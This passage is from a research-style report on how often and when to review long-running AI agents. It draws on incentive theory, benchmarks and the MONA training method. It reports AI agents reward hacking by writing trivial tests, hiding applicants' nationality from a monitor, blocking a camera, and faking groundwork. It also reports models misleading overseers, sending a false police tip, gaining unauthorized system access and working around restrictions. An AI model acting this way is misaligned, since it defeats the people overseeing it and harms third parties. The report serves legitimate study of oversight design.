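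| The agent lost track of its earlier work | Possible | Less likely | Possible |
| The later stages were too hard on their own | Possible | Mostly ruled out | Does not apply |
| The agent was working for the next review | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| The agent planned poorly | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Training had taught it to favor immediate results | Possible | Possible | Possible |

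The checkpoint study leaves the most questions open. In their basic prompt, Orlanski and colleagues told the agent to solve the current specification and added, "That is all you need to do." They did not mention in any of their three prompts that more checkpoints would follow, so an agent that wrote code only for the current checkpoint was following its instructions. The agent also started each new checkpoint without the earlier conversation, so it had to work out from the code why it had made its earlier choices.

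In the milestone study, Deng and colleagues told agents that new tasks could arrive and asked them to avoid undoing earlier fixes. Each agent worked in one continuous session, but the software summarized older material when the session grew too long. Agents searched the code more after these summaries, which suggests that they had lost some detail and were trying to recover it.

The agents running the shop were told from the start that they had 365 days and should maximize total assets, but their memory was limited. The simpler framework reminded the agent to save notes, then cut a history of 160,000 tokens to the latest 30,000. In one run with the other framework, Qwen3.7-Max mistakenly recalled on day 282 that the job ended on day 285. It stopped filling empty places in the shop, although 83 days remained.

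None of these studies can isolate the effect of training, because none compares copies of the same model trained on early rewards with copies trained on late ones. The ProCredit experiments on turn-level rewards did compare discount factors in training, but on tasks that took only tens of turns.

The newest models in these benchmarks are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, so the results do not cover models released in autumn 2026. Newer models may well score higher, but their code will not necessarily be tidier. Average erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT 5.5, but it rose from 0.70 with Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7, even though Opus 4.7 passed the main tests more often. Erosion may therefore depend on how a company trains its models as well as on how capable they are.

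### A direct test of review intervals

None of the studies above varies the review interval while keeping the task and the final score the same. Researchers could do this by adapting the checkpoint problems. Every agent would get the same memory, budget and eight stages of requirements, and would know that the project had eight stages. Only the review interval would differ, with reviews after every stage, every two stages, every four stages or only at the end.

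The researchers would also tell half of the agents that interim scores were only for the record, and the other half that the average interim score made up half of their grade. Threatening to stop weak projects early would be more realistic, but carrying out the threat would leave those projects with no final value to measure. The lemonade-stand experiment had this problem with participants who were stopped halfway.

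Agents should not see their interim scores until the project is over. A score can show that something is broken, so agents reviewed more often would otherwise have more chances to fix problems. Another group could see its scores immediately, to measure how much this information helps.

For every project, the researchers would measure a final value that the agents never see. It could combine the results of hidden tests run after the eighth stage with how much work a fresh agent needs to add an unannounced ninth feature. The second measure would detect code that works but is hard to extend.

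The agents must also face a real conflict between early and late results. Orlanski and colleagues set no limit on turns or cost, so an agent could try to pass the current tests and also build for the future. A tight budget at each stage would force it to choose. In half of the projects, a general design should improve later results, as in the code search tool. In the rest, it should never help, so the quick design is the right one. Researchers could then tell good judgment from a fixed preference for elaborate work.

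If reviews cause short-termism, the final value of the work should fall as the interval between reviews gets shorter, mainly when the scores have consequences and a general design would help in the long run. Poor planning or memory should reduce final value under every schedule, including a single review at the end.

A habit learned in training could also appear under every review schedule, so detecting it would take a second experiment. Researchers would train one copy of a model on its score at each stage and another only on the hidden final value, then give both copies the same new projects without reviews.

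The number of runs needed to compare two schedules depends on how much an agent's results vary. In the simulated shop, the standard deviation of Qwen3.7-Max's final assets in the richer framework was 55% of the average. At that level, researchers would need about 120 runs per schedule for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference. For GPT-5.6 Sol in the simpler framework, the standard deviation was 3.3% of the average, so a handful of runs would be enough. Both estimates come from only three runs, so a pilot study should come first.

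## Choosing how often to review, and whether to announce it

A principal who schedules reviews of a long job has to weigh the cost of each review against the harm that undetected faults do in the meantime. A simple model captures this trade-off. Each review costs c. Faults appear at an average rate of λ per period, and each costs h per period until a review finds it. If reviews come every T periods and find every fault, a fault lasts T/2 periods on average, so the total cost per period is

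c/T + λhT/2.

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, at

T = √(2c/λh).

Suppose a review costs 2 and a fault appears once every ten periods on average, so λ is 0.1.

| Harm per period from a fault (h) | Best interval, in periods | Cost per period at the best interval | Cost per period with a review every four periods |
|---|---|---|---|
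| 1 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 20.5 |

When h is 1, the best interval is longer than the four-period job, so the long plan can overtake the short one before anyone reviews it. When h is 100, the principal should review more than once per period, even though the long plan trails the short one until the fourth period. The central problem in choosing a review interval is that costly faults require frequent reviews, which do the most to discourage long plans.

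The formula also leaves out what the long plan is worth. Suppose the long plan returns 6 more than the short one, but the agent will follow it only if reviews are at least four periods apart. When h is 10, waiting four periods costs an extra 0.5 per period, or 2 over the whole job, so the principal should wait. When h is 100, waiting costs an extra 57. The principal breaks even when h is about 19.

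*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar calculation to decide what share of an AI agent's actions a person should review, assuming that unreviewed errors lead to more errors. The best share is about a fifth if the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, and almost all if the harm is 80% of the cost.

Short review intervals are currently common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

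### Faults that reviews miss or cannot undo

The model assumes that finding a fault stops the harm. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents' mistakes can be irreversible. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, a review an hour later helps no more than one a week later. The principal has to check such an action before it happens. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes software that pauses for a person's approval before predefined actions and lets routine work continue. This could ease the conflict. Once approvals cover the most dangerous actions, the remaining faults have a lower h, so the principal can review the rest of the work less often.

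Reviewers also miss faults. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which people who checked an agent's record of its steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

When reviewers miss faults, whether to review more often depends on why they miss them. Suppose each review finds half of the existing faults, h is 1, and the other numbers stay the same. If every fault has a new 50% chance of being found at each review, the best interval falls from 6.3 periods to 3.7, because extra reviews can find faults that earlier ones missed. If half of all faults are invisible to the reviewer however often they look, the best interval rises to 8.9, because extra reviews can find only the other half.

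The second case may be common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific problems. Repeating the same checks more often would not have helped much. Very frequent reviews can also make each review worse, since *Agent-Native Applications* warns that people judge less carefully when approval requests come too often or under time pressure.

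### Announced dates and bunched effort

An agent that knows the date of its next review can neglect the work for a while and catch up just before the review. Economists call this window dressing.

Suppose an agent discounts future penalties by 10% per month of delay, compounded continuously. With a review every 12 months, the penalty for poor work has a weight of 0.30 in the agent's decisions just after a review, 0.55 halfway to the next one and 1 just before it. If the agent finds good work worthwhile only when that weight is at least 0.45, it will slack for about the first four months after each review.

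Now suppose reviews come at random, averaging one a year, and are equally likely at every moment. However long ago the last review was, the agent expects the same wait until the next, so the penalty always weighs

(1/12) / (1/12 + 0.1) = 0.45.

The agent then always has enough reason to work. The average weight is higher under the fixed schedule, at 0.58, but much of that weight falls in the months before a review, when the agent would have worked anyway.

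The 10% can come from impatience or from how quickly the effects of today's work fade. A restaurant that cleans its kitchen in January may have a dirty one by December, so a December inspection gives it little reason to clean in January. Bunching is therefore worst when the reviewer sees only the current state of the work. If the reviewer can see a complete record, the agent cannot hide ten months of neglect by working hard for the last two.

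*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes managing long-lived AI agents with randomized audits, so that an agent cannot predict which of its claims the system will check. It argues that predictable audits are equivalent to no audits for an agent that games them, which is true if the agent knows which claims are safe to falsify. A predictable date matters less, since even the yearly review above keeps the agent working for eight months out of twelve.

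### When fixed dates are better

If reviews are equally likely at every moment, the average time from a fault to the next review is a full average interval, instead of half an interval with fixed dates. This is because random reviews sometimes come in quick succession, when there is little new to find, and sometimes leave long gaps. The cost in the first model becomes c/T + λhT, and its lowest value is 41% higher than with fixed dates.

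Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, analyze this trade-off between learning and keeping the agent working. In their main model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, but effort makes high quality more likely. Each inspection reveals the current quality to the public. The firm cares about its reputation, the probability the public assigns to high quality, and nobody can fine it. The inspector commits to a schedule that must make full effort worthwhile at all times.

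They show that the firm will always make this effort if, at every moment,

average of e^(−ρτ) ≥ q.

Here τ is the time until the next inspection, and ρ combines the firm's impatience with the rate at which quality changes. The average is the weight from the example above. The threshold q is the cost of effort divided by the benefit that effort would bring if an inspection followed immediately.

If the inspector cares only about motivating the firm, random inspections at a constant rate are cheapest. They keep the weight exactly at q, whereas a fixed schedule that is strict enough just after an inspection is stricter than necessary later. If the inspector mainly wants information and motivation is not a concern, fixed dates are best, because another inspection right after the last one would reveal nothing new. When both matter, the best schedule either is fixed or combines a quiet period with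 random inspections.

Varas and colleagues also find that fixed dates work better for cheap inspections, and random dates for expensive ones. When inspections are cheap, the inspector checks often to get information, and these checks are frequent enough to motivate the firm even if it knows the dates in advance.

Varas and colleagues compare the theory with practice. American restaurants face random hygiene inspections, perhaps because a kitchen is easy to clean for a known date. Aircraft undergo certain checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, mainly to detect hazards. These examples fit the model but do not test it. They also cite a field experiment in which companies that received random safety inspections had 9.4% fewer injuries than companies that received none. This shows that inspections can reduce injuries, but not that random ones work better than scheduled ones.

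### A quiet period for long plans

Random timing prevents bunching, but a review can still come before a long plan yields results. If reviews average one every 6.3 periods, there is a 38% chance of at least one during the first three periods, while the long plan is still behind. Reducing that chance to 5% would require an average interval of about 58 periods.

The mixed schedule can avoid this problem. It starts with a quiet period with no inspections. When it ends, the inspector either inspects immediately, with a set probability, or switches to random timing. Varas and colleagues include the quiet period because early inspections reveal little, but the period could also protect a plan that needs time.

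The three schedules below all keep the weight of the next review at 0.45 or more, at the same 10% per month as before. We assume each period of the long plan takes a month.

| Schedule | Average time between reviews | Chance of a review in the first three months |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | 7.9 months | None |
| Random at a constant rate | 12 months | 22% |
| Four quiet months, then possibly random | 11.1 months | None |

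In the third schedule, the principal reviews the agent at the end of month 4 with 41% probability. If that review doesn't happen, the next one comes at a random time, at an average rate of one a year, and the schedule then restarts. Four protected months therefore require only about 8% more reviews than fully random timing, and the agent never has a reason to slack.

The quiet period in this example cannot be longer than 7.9 months, because a longer one would lead the agent to slack at the start. It also protects only plans that begin just after a review. The principal has to tolerate faults for four months, so the quiet period does not help when faults are very harmful. The firm in Varas and colleagues' model chooses only how much effort to make, so their proof does not cover using the schedule to protect long plans.

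### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

The best timing also depends on the agent's goal. Ball and Knoepfle (2023) studied projects that end in a breakthrough or a breakdown. They found that predictable inspections motivate best when the agent must achieve a breakthrough, and random ones when it must avoid a breakdown (as summarized in *Relational enforcement*, Achim and Knoepfle, 2024).

In this model, the principal keeps to an inspection schedule and ends the project if an inspection reveals past shirking. Suppose first that a researcher who works has a breakthrough at a rate of 10% per month, one who shirks never does, and the principal plans an inspection for month 12. If the researcher works, the project has only a 30% chance of still running by then, so the principal will probably never have to pay for the inspection, whereas a researcher who shirks is certain to face it. A late, fixed inspection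 is therefore a strong threat at a low expected cost.

For a guard at a power plant, by contrast, early inspections are better value. Suppose an accident happens at a rate of 10% per month if the guard shirks and never otherwise. If the principal plans an inspection for month 12, they will certainly have to pay for it if the guard is honest, but a guard who shirks has only a 30% chance of still being there to fail it. However, if the principal inspected only early, the guard could wait until the inspections ended and then shirk, so the best schedule keeps the risk of inspection constant.

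These results assume that an inspection reveals any past shirking. If inspections are less reliable, the principal gains from spacing them out, because a second inspection soon after the first is unlikely to find anything new. Fixed dates can then be best even for some maintenance work. If the agent can erase the traces of shirking by working hard just before an inspection, random timing becomes attractive again.

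Many long plans resemble research more than guarding, so under this model, announced reviews suit them better. But a project can involve both kinds of work. An AI agent developing a new product may also maintain a customer database, and the principal could give those tasks different review schedules.

### Keeping a promise to review at random

Random reviews work only if the principal carries them out. A review costs money and is unlikely to find anything once the agent is behaving well, so the principal is tempted to skip it. The agent will notice if a review with a fixed date is missed, but when the timing is random, it cannot easily tell whether a review was skipped or none was due.

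Achim and Knoepfle study a principal who can fine an agent and an agent who reports its own violations. They find that predictable inspections are best when the principal cannot commit to a schedule, because each inspection proves that the principal is still paying attention. Random inspections cost less if the principal can commit.

They suggest two ways to make the commitment credible. One is to have different institutions plan and carry out the audits. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the regulator BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank carries them out, so the institution that chooses the audits does not bear their cost. The other is to inspect a fixed share of a large group and publish the results. Each agent still cannot predict its own inspection, but everyone can see whether the correct share was inspected.

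A principal might also try to replace reviews with larger penalties or rewards. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) considers a company that inspects a random share of an AI agent's work, such as 10% of the code modules that pass an initial test. In theory, the company can always reduce its expected payment further by inspecting less often and paying proportionally more when an inspection goes well. But the agent's owner would then face a tiny chance of an enormous payment, which would put off anyone who dislikes risk even slightly.

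Larger penalties can also fail to improve behavior when the inspector chooses whether to look. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes this as a "paradox of penalties". A larger penalty lets the inspector deter the agent with fewer inspections, so inspections become rarer and the rate of good behavior stays the same. In laboratory experiments, people inspected less when penalties were higher, but offenders reacted to the penalties more than the theory predicts.

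### Judging several periods together

A principal can also judge the results of several periods together instead of separately. This lengthens the measurement window and can improve incentives even when the work involves no long-term plan.

Suppose a check looks bad 20% of the time when an agent works properly and 50% of the time when it cuts corners. Cutting corners for one period gains the agent 1. The principal can either penalize the agent after every bad check, or wait for two checks and penalize it only if both are bad.

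| Rule | Smallest penalty that deters cutting corners | Average total penalty for an honest agent over two periods |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize each bad check | 3.3 | 1.33 |
| Penalize only two bad checks out of two | 16.7 | 0.67 |

The second rule halves the harm to honest agents because they seldom have two bad checks in a row. Extending it to three checks keeps the honest agent's average penalty at 0.67 for the whole window, but the penalty has to increase by another factor of five. If dismissal is the harshest penalty the principal can impose, that limits how long the window can be.

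The agent also must not see the first result until both checks are over. A good first result rules out any penalty, so an agent that knew about it could safely cut corners in the second period.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) develops this idea for partners who monitor each other. It compares three changes: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and faster reporting of accumulated information. All three have the same effect if partners can observe each other perfectly. If observation is noisy, a lower interest rate makes cooperation easier, but shorter periods and faster reporting make it harder when the interest rate is already low. Faster reports give partners more occasions to punish each other by mistake and more information to exploit.

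Waiting for more evidence also delays the penalty. In an example in *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026), the principal reviews an AI agent's tasks in blocks of n and restricts its access if any task in the block produces a warning sign. This deters a deviation that gains the agent g if

g ≤ δⁿ(1 − 0.6ⁿ)L,

where L is what the agent loses from the restriction and δ is its discount factor per task. With a more informative test, 4/15 replaces 0.6. The table shows the largest gain that the principal can deter, as a share of L, when δ is 0.9.

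| Tasks per block | Weaker test | More informative test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Blocks of three or four tasks work best with the weaker test, and blocks of two with the better one. Longer blocks are therefore better when the evidence is noisy, up to a point. The condition does not include the harm of restricting an honest agent by mistake. If a single false warning is enough to restrict an agent, this mistake becomes more likely in a longer block.

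### Pooled bonuses and early success

Pooling can make bonuses cheaper too. In *On reporting frequency and intertemporal substitution effects*, Lukas (2017) models an agent who works for two periods and whose pay cannot be negative. Suppose effort costs the agent 1 per period and raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%. If the principal pays a bonus for each success, the bonus must be 3.33, and the principal expects to pay 4 in total. If the principal instead pays a single bonus of 7.41 only if both periods succeed, the expected total is 2.67. Again, the agent must not know the first result, because a failure would remove any reason to work in the second period.

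Lukas then considers jobs in which early success makes later success harder. For example, a manager who cuts costs in the first half of the year leaves less waste to cut in the second. If a manager who coasts has little chance of early success, a single evaluation at the end is nearly always better. If coasting often succeeds, separate evaluations can be better, because a manager judged only on the total could coast in the first half and find the same savings later. In one example, a coasting manager has a 50% chance of success in the first period, and separate evaluations are better if hard work raises that chance to less than 75%.

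In the model, the principal uses results only to set pay. As Lukas notes, the model leaves out what the principal could learn about the manager's ability, which would favor more frequent evaluation. It also leaves out the chance to stop a failing project.

Pooling results from several periods helps long plans only if the principal combines them so that a strong later result can make up for a weak early one. In the four-period example, the long plan has the higher total, 16 to 10. It would also avoid a penalty that applies only if every period looks bad, because it does well in periods 3 and 4. But it would never earn a bonus that requires success in every period, because its early results are weak.

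In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022), the principal chooses both what evidence monitoring produces and how to respond to it. If the agent must work whenever employed, the best design uses rare but convincing signs of shirking, which arrive at random times and lead to immediate dismissal. The principal ignores weaker evidence, because reacting to it would show the agent how secure its job is and let it adjust its effort. The longer an agent has stayed, the more it has to lose, so the signs become rarer and more precise. A trusted agent would face fewer but more thorough reviews.

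### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

Most of these models assume that the agent loses something if a later review goes badly. This may not be true of an AI agent that the principal can easily copy, reset or replace. If the principal deletes an agent's memory after each job, a review next month cannot affect the copy that did the work, whether or not the principal announces the date. Dismissal is also a weak threat if training has not made the agent prefer to stay in use.

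The system in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* adds a short statement of the agent's pay, tenure and role to its prompt before each task. The agent then has information about its stake, but whether this changes its behavior depends on the model's training. During training, the stake is the reward, and with γ at 1, discounting causes no bunching. The agent may still learn to tidy up just before a check if the check covers only the final state.

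Surprise is also harder to maintain in training, because an agent that repeats the same job thousands of times can learn when reviews happen even if nobody announces them. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) compares audits at regular intervals with audits at four pseudo-random rounds out of twelve. It fixes the random seed to make the test repeatable. A training program would need a new draw for every run, or the agent could learn the four rounds.

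Other assumptions fit AI agents better than people. A principal can have a program draw the review times, carry out the reviews and record them, which makes skipping one harder. Software can withhold interim scores from the agent, as pooling requires. It can also keep a detailed record of the agent's actions, so a review can cover the whole interval and leave less room for window dressing. Reliable automated checks make reviews cheap, which favors fixed dates in the model by Varas and colleagues. Human review is still expensive, so random timing may suit it better.

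A company that dismisses an employee has to recruit and train another, which gives it some reason to be patient. A principal who can start a new copy of an agent in seconds has less reason to tolerate weak early results, and may break a promise not to review the agent for a set period if the long-term plan falls behind.

A principal running many copies of the same model can also review each one less often. Suppose 100 copies work on separate long jobs and the principal reviews five at random in each period. Each copy has only a 14% chance of being reviewed in the first three periods, but the principal does 15 reviews in that time. If a fault comes from the model and appears in every copy, the first five reviews can expose it. A fault that arises by chance in a single copy will probably go unnoticed, so this approach works best when the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

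## Watching often while rewarding late results

Reviewing an agent less often gives its long-term plans time to produce results, but it also lets faults do harm for longer. A principal can instead keep reviewing the agent often and change what it gains or loses from each review. This is usually the better choice for AI agents, because they can do harm in seconds and their developers have sometimes taken months to notice.

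### When nobody looks for months

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a police site, it filled in a form claiming that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description.

*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the model's instructions told it never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The tip had gone to spam, so it never reached the homicide investigators, but the police called the delay unacceptable.

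This was a failure to notice, not a decision to review the model rarely. But a delay of 72 days is typical of reviews 144 days apart, because with fixed review dates a fault lasts half an interval on average. A review the next morning would have come too late to stop the tip, but Anthropic could have warned the police at once and corrected the instructions before further runs.

A full record does not solve the problem unless someone reads it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a test from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the model access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents and missed this one, which it found only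 in August. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other cases as serious.

Reviewers who look only at results can also miss bad conduct. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted sensitive forms, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. According to the Associated Press report *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most were what Anthropic calls "persistence", meaning that the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that does this may finish more tasks, so a reviewer who sees only finished tasks may prefer it.

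### Pay that arrives later

One way to watch closely without encouraging short-termism is to delay the agent's reward. *Dynamic CEO Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, 2012) models a chief executive who can temporarily inflate earnings and save privately to undo the effect of a pay contract. In this model, the company can implement the best contract by putting the executive's expected pay into an account of cash and company shares and releasing it gradually.

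The company also adjusts the account so that enough of it stays in shares to keep the executive working. Suppose the account holds $6 million in shares and $4 million in cash, and the share price halves. Shares then make up only 43% of the account. To restore the original 60%, the company uses $1.2 million of the cash to buy shares. This restores the executive's incentive without giving the executive extra money for the poor result.

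Gradual release discourages the executive from inflating earnings. Suppose a trick raises the share price by $1 this year but leaves it $2 below its original level from next year on. If the executive can sell a fraction f of the shares this year, the average gain per share is

f − 2(1 − f),

which is positive only if f is more than two-thirds. An executive who can sell everything on retiring has an f of 1 in the final year. *Dynamic Incentive Accounts*, an earlier version of the paper, therefore has the account continue to release pay after the executive leaves.

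The board can still check the company's figures every day under this scheme. In Stein's model, delaying the manager's pay would reduce the temptation to raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's. The studies of vesting dates and long-term pay support the general idea, but they did not test this kind of account. The executive also has to wait longer and bear more risk, and so may ask for higher pay.

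### Delaying the reward for a trained model

A developer can do something similar in training by recording what the agent does on a job, waiting for the final result, and only then updating the model to strengthen the actions that led to good results. Reviewers can inspect the work in the meantime without affecting the reward. If the discount factor γ is 1, the delay does not reduce the weight of the final result.

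A six-month job produces its reward six months after it starts. Running 1,000 jobs in parallel would give the developer 1,000 rewards at once, but they would all be for choices made by a model that is by then six months old. They may be a poor guide to what a newer model should change.

The developer could give a provisional reward early and correct it later, much as potential-based shaping does, as long as the correction also applies to runs that stop early.

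Delaying the reward achieves little if early scores still determine which versions of the model are kept, or if the trained agent does not respond to promises of a later reward.

ProCredit provides the closest evidence for AI agents. Removing the discount on later rewards helped its agents complete tasks that took tens of turns, though such tasks are much shorter than a six-month plan.

### Rewarding a forecast of the final result

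A principal doesn't have to wait for the final result if early evidence can predict it. Cancer researchers, for example, sometimes use tumor size as a stand-in, or surrogate, for mortality. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several early measures into one forecast of a long-term outcome.

They start with data that include both the early measures S and the long-term outcome Y. From these they estimate the average outcome for each combination of early measures:

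index(s) = average of Y when S = s.

They then calculate this index for the people in a new experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between those who received the treatment and those who did not.

In the 2019 version of the paper, Athey and colleagues tried this on a job training program in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the program's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, was 35% smaller than when observing the long-term outcome directly.

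A principal could score the four-period job in the same way. Suppose that in past jobs, the final value was on average equal to the running total after period 2 plus 1.5 times the amount of groundwork done by then, on a scale from 0 to 10. If an agent on the short plan has done 2 points of groundwork and one on the long plan has done 10, their scores are

7 + 1.5 × 2 = 10 and 1 + 1.5 × 10 = 16.

The principal can then reward the right plan halfway through the job, even though its running total is still far behind.

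The method depends on strong assumptions. Among people with the same early measures, the treatment must make no further difference to the outcome. If the long plan also builds customers' trust and nobody measures that trust, the index will be too low. The relationship between the early measures and the outcome must be the same in the old data and the new case, which is doubtful if the old data come from human programmers or an earlier AI model. The people who receive the treatment must also be comparable to those who do not.

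*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) points out that earlier surrogate methods were designed for short treatments with long-term effects. An agent on a six-month job is more like a long-running treatment, because what it does after the review also affects the outcome. A forecast made in month 2 will be wrong if the agent later behaves differently from the agents in the old data.

### How an agent can game the forecast

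Rewarding an agent for a high index gives it a reason to raise the early measures without improving the final result. For example, an agent on the short plan could write design documents that nobody will use. If this raises its measured groundwork from 2 to 7, its score becomes 7 + 1.5 × 7 = 17.5. That beats the long plan's 16, although the agent's work is still worth only 10.

This problem does not show up in the old data, because the agents in them had no reason to fake groundwork. The trainees in California could not game the index either, since the researchers calculated it afterwards.

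The principal can reduce the problem with measures the agent cannot easily fake, such as how quickly another programmer can add a feature. The principal should also follow some jobs to the end and check whether high scores still predict good results. Keeping the formula secret may help with a single job, but it gives little protection in training, where an agent can learn from thousands of rewards what raises its score.

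### A short horizon with a far-sighted overseer

An overseer can also judge whether an action is likely to help later, without waiting for the outcome or relying on a fixed formula. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a training method that uses such judgments. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed it to prevent some forms of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want.

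Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two actions that work only in combination. For example, an agent might write an easy test in one step and earn a high reward for passing it in the next. An overseer who looks at each step separately may see nothing wrong.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action aᵢ in state sᵢ that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected value of [γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …].

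The terms in brackets are later rewards. They strengthen an early action that makes a later hack possible. MONA removes them and trains the agent to maximize

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's consequences. If an agent writes an easy test now, the reward it later gets for passing does not strengthen the decision to write the test.

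MONA can still teach an agent to follow a long plan. At the first step of the four-period example, the short plan returns 4 and the long plan returns 0, so myopic optimisation without approval would favor the short one. An overseer who correctly forecasts the later returns adds 6 to the short plan and 16 to the long one, for totals of 10 and 16. The agent then learns to start the long plan, unless the overseer underestimates the long plan's advantage in later returns by more than 6.

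Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best plan if the overseer's approval always equals the expected value of acting optimally from then on. If the approval equals the expected value of letting an expert take over, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results assume that the overseer's estimates are exact and that training works perfectly.

### Three tests of MONA

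Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three simple environments. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier actions.

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A second model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write overly simple tests, sometimes with the same correct answer for every test. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on better tests that it never saw. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

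In the second, the same model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept them based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time.

The agent with ordinary training learned to hide each applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not notice. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this agent's performance fell sharply. The change had no such effect on the agent trained with MONA, which scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

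The third environment was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push both boxes in and collect two rewards. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

These results are good evidence that training on later rewards can teach multi-step hacking. But the researchers designed each environment to allow a hack, so the results do not show how often hacks are possible in real jobs. The two language-model environments also had only two steps each.

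### What a short horizon costs

An agent trained with MONA may not learn a good plan if the overseer cannot see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made in a 2016 match against a champion. Top players first thought the move was a mistake, but it later proved brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have discouraged it.

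A designer can choose a compromise by counting rewards over the next M steps and adding the overseer's approval at the end:

expected value of [rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γrᴵ(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + … + γᴹrᴵ(sᵢ₊ᴍ, aᵢ₊ᴍ)] + rᴬ.

In the grid, lengthening the horizon made hacking more likely, but the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well when the overseer's judgments were less accurate. Even when those judgments were very inaccurate, the agent performed well without hacking at some horizons.

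Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first, and to reserve MONA for much more capable systems or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) follows up on the grid experiment. In data released by DeepMind, an agent with ordinary training hacked the reward 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The approval used in MONA training came from an overseer with perfect knowledge of the task, so Heath replaced it with approval from a trained model, which is closer to what a real project would have.

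The best of these agents never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and attributes the failures to too little training. The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can barely do the task may also be unable to hack the reward.

### When the overseer is the weak point

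MONA removes the incentive to set up a later hack, but an agent can still gain by misleading the overseer now. In the four-period example, suppose an agent on the short plan can persuade the overseer that the plan's later returns will be 17 instead of 6. Its total reward is then 21, more than the long plan's 16, so training strengthens both the short plan and the persuasion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that letting agents explain their actions before the overseer judges them can make it worse.

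The chatbots trained on immediate ratings misled their raters in this way, and RLHS reduced the problem by showing raters a simulated outcome before they rated. MONA cannot fix this problem, because a single misleading answer is enough to earn the reward.

But showing the overseer an outcome can bring back multi-step hacking. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The agent again encoded the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, because this led the copy to make the decisions that earned a reward. The researchers therefore prefer to base approval on forecasts and to address misleading claims in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for checking them.

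The safer method depends mainly on whether the agent can distort the final measurement and whether the overseer can check the agent's claims. The recommendations below are inferences from these experiments, and no study has compared all four cases.

| | Overseer can check the agent's claims | Overseer cannot check them |
|---|---|---|
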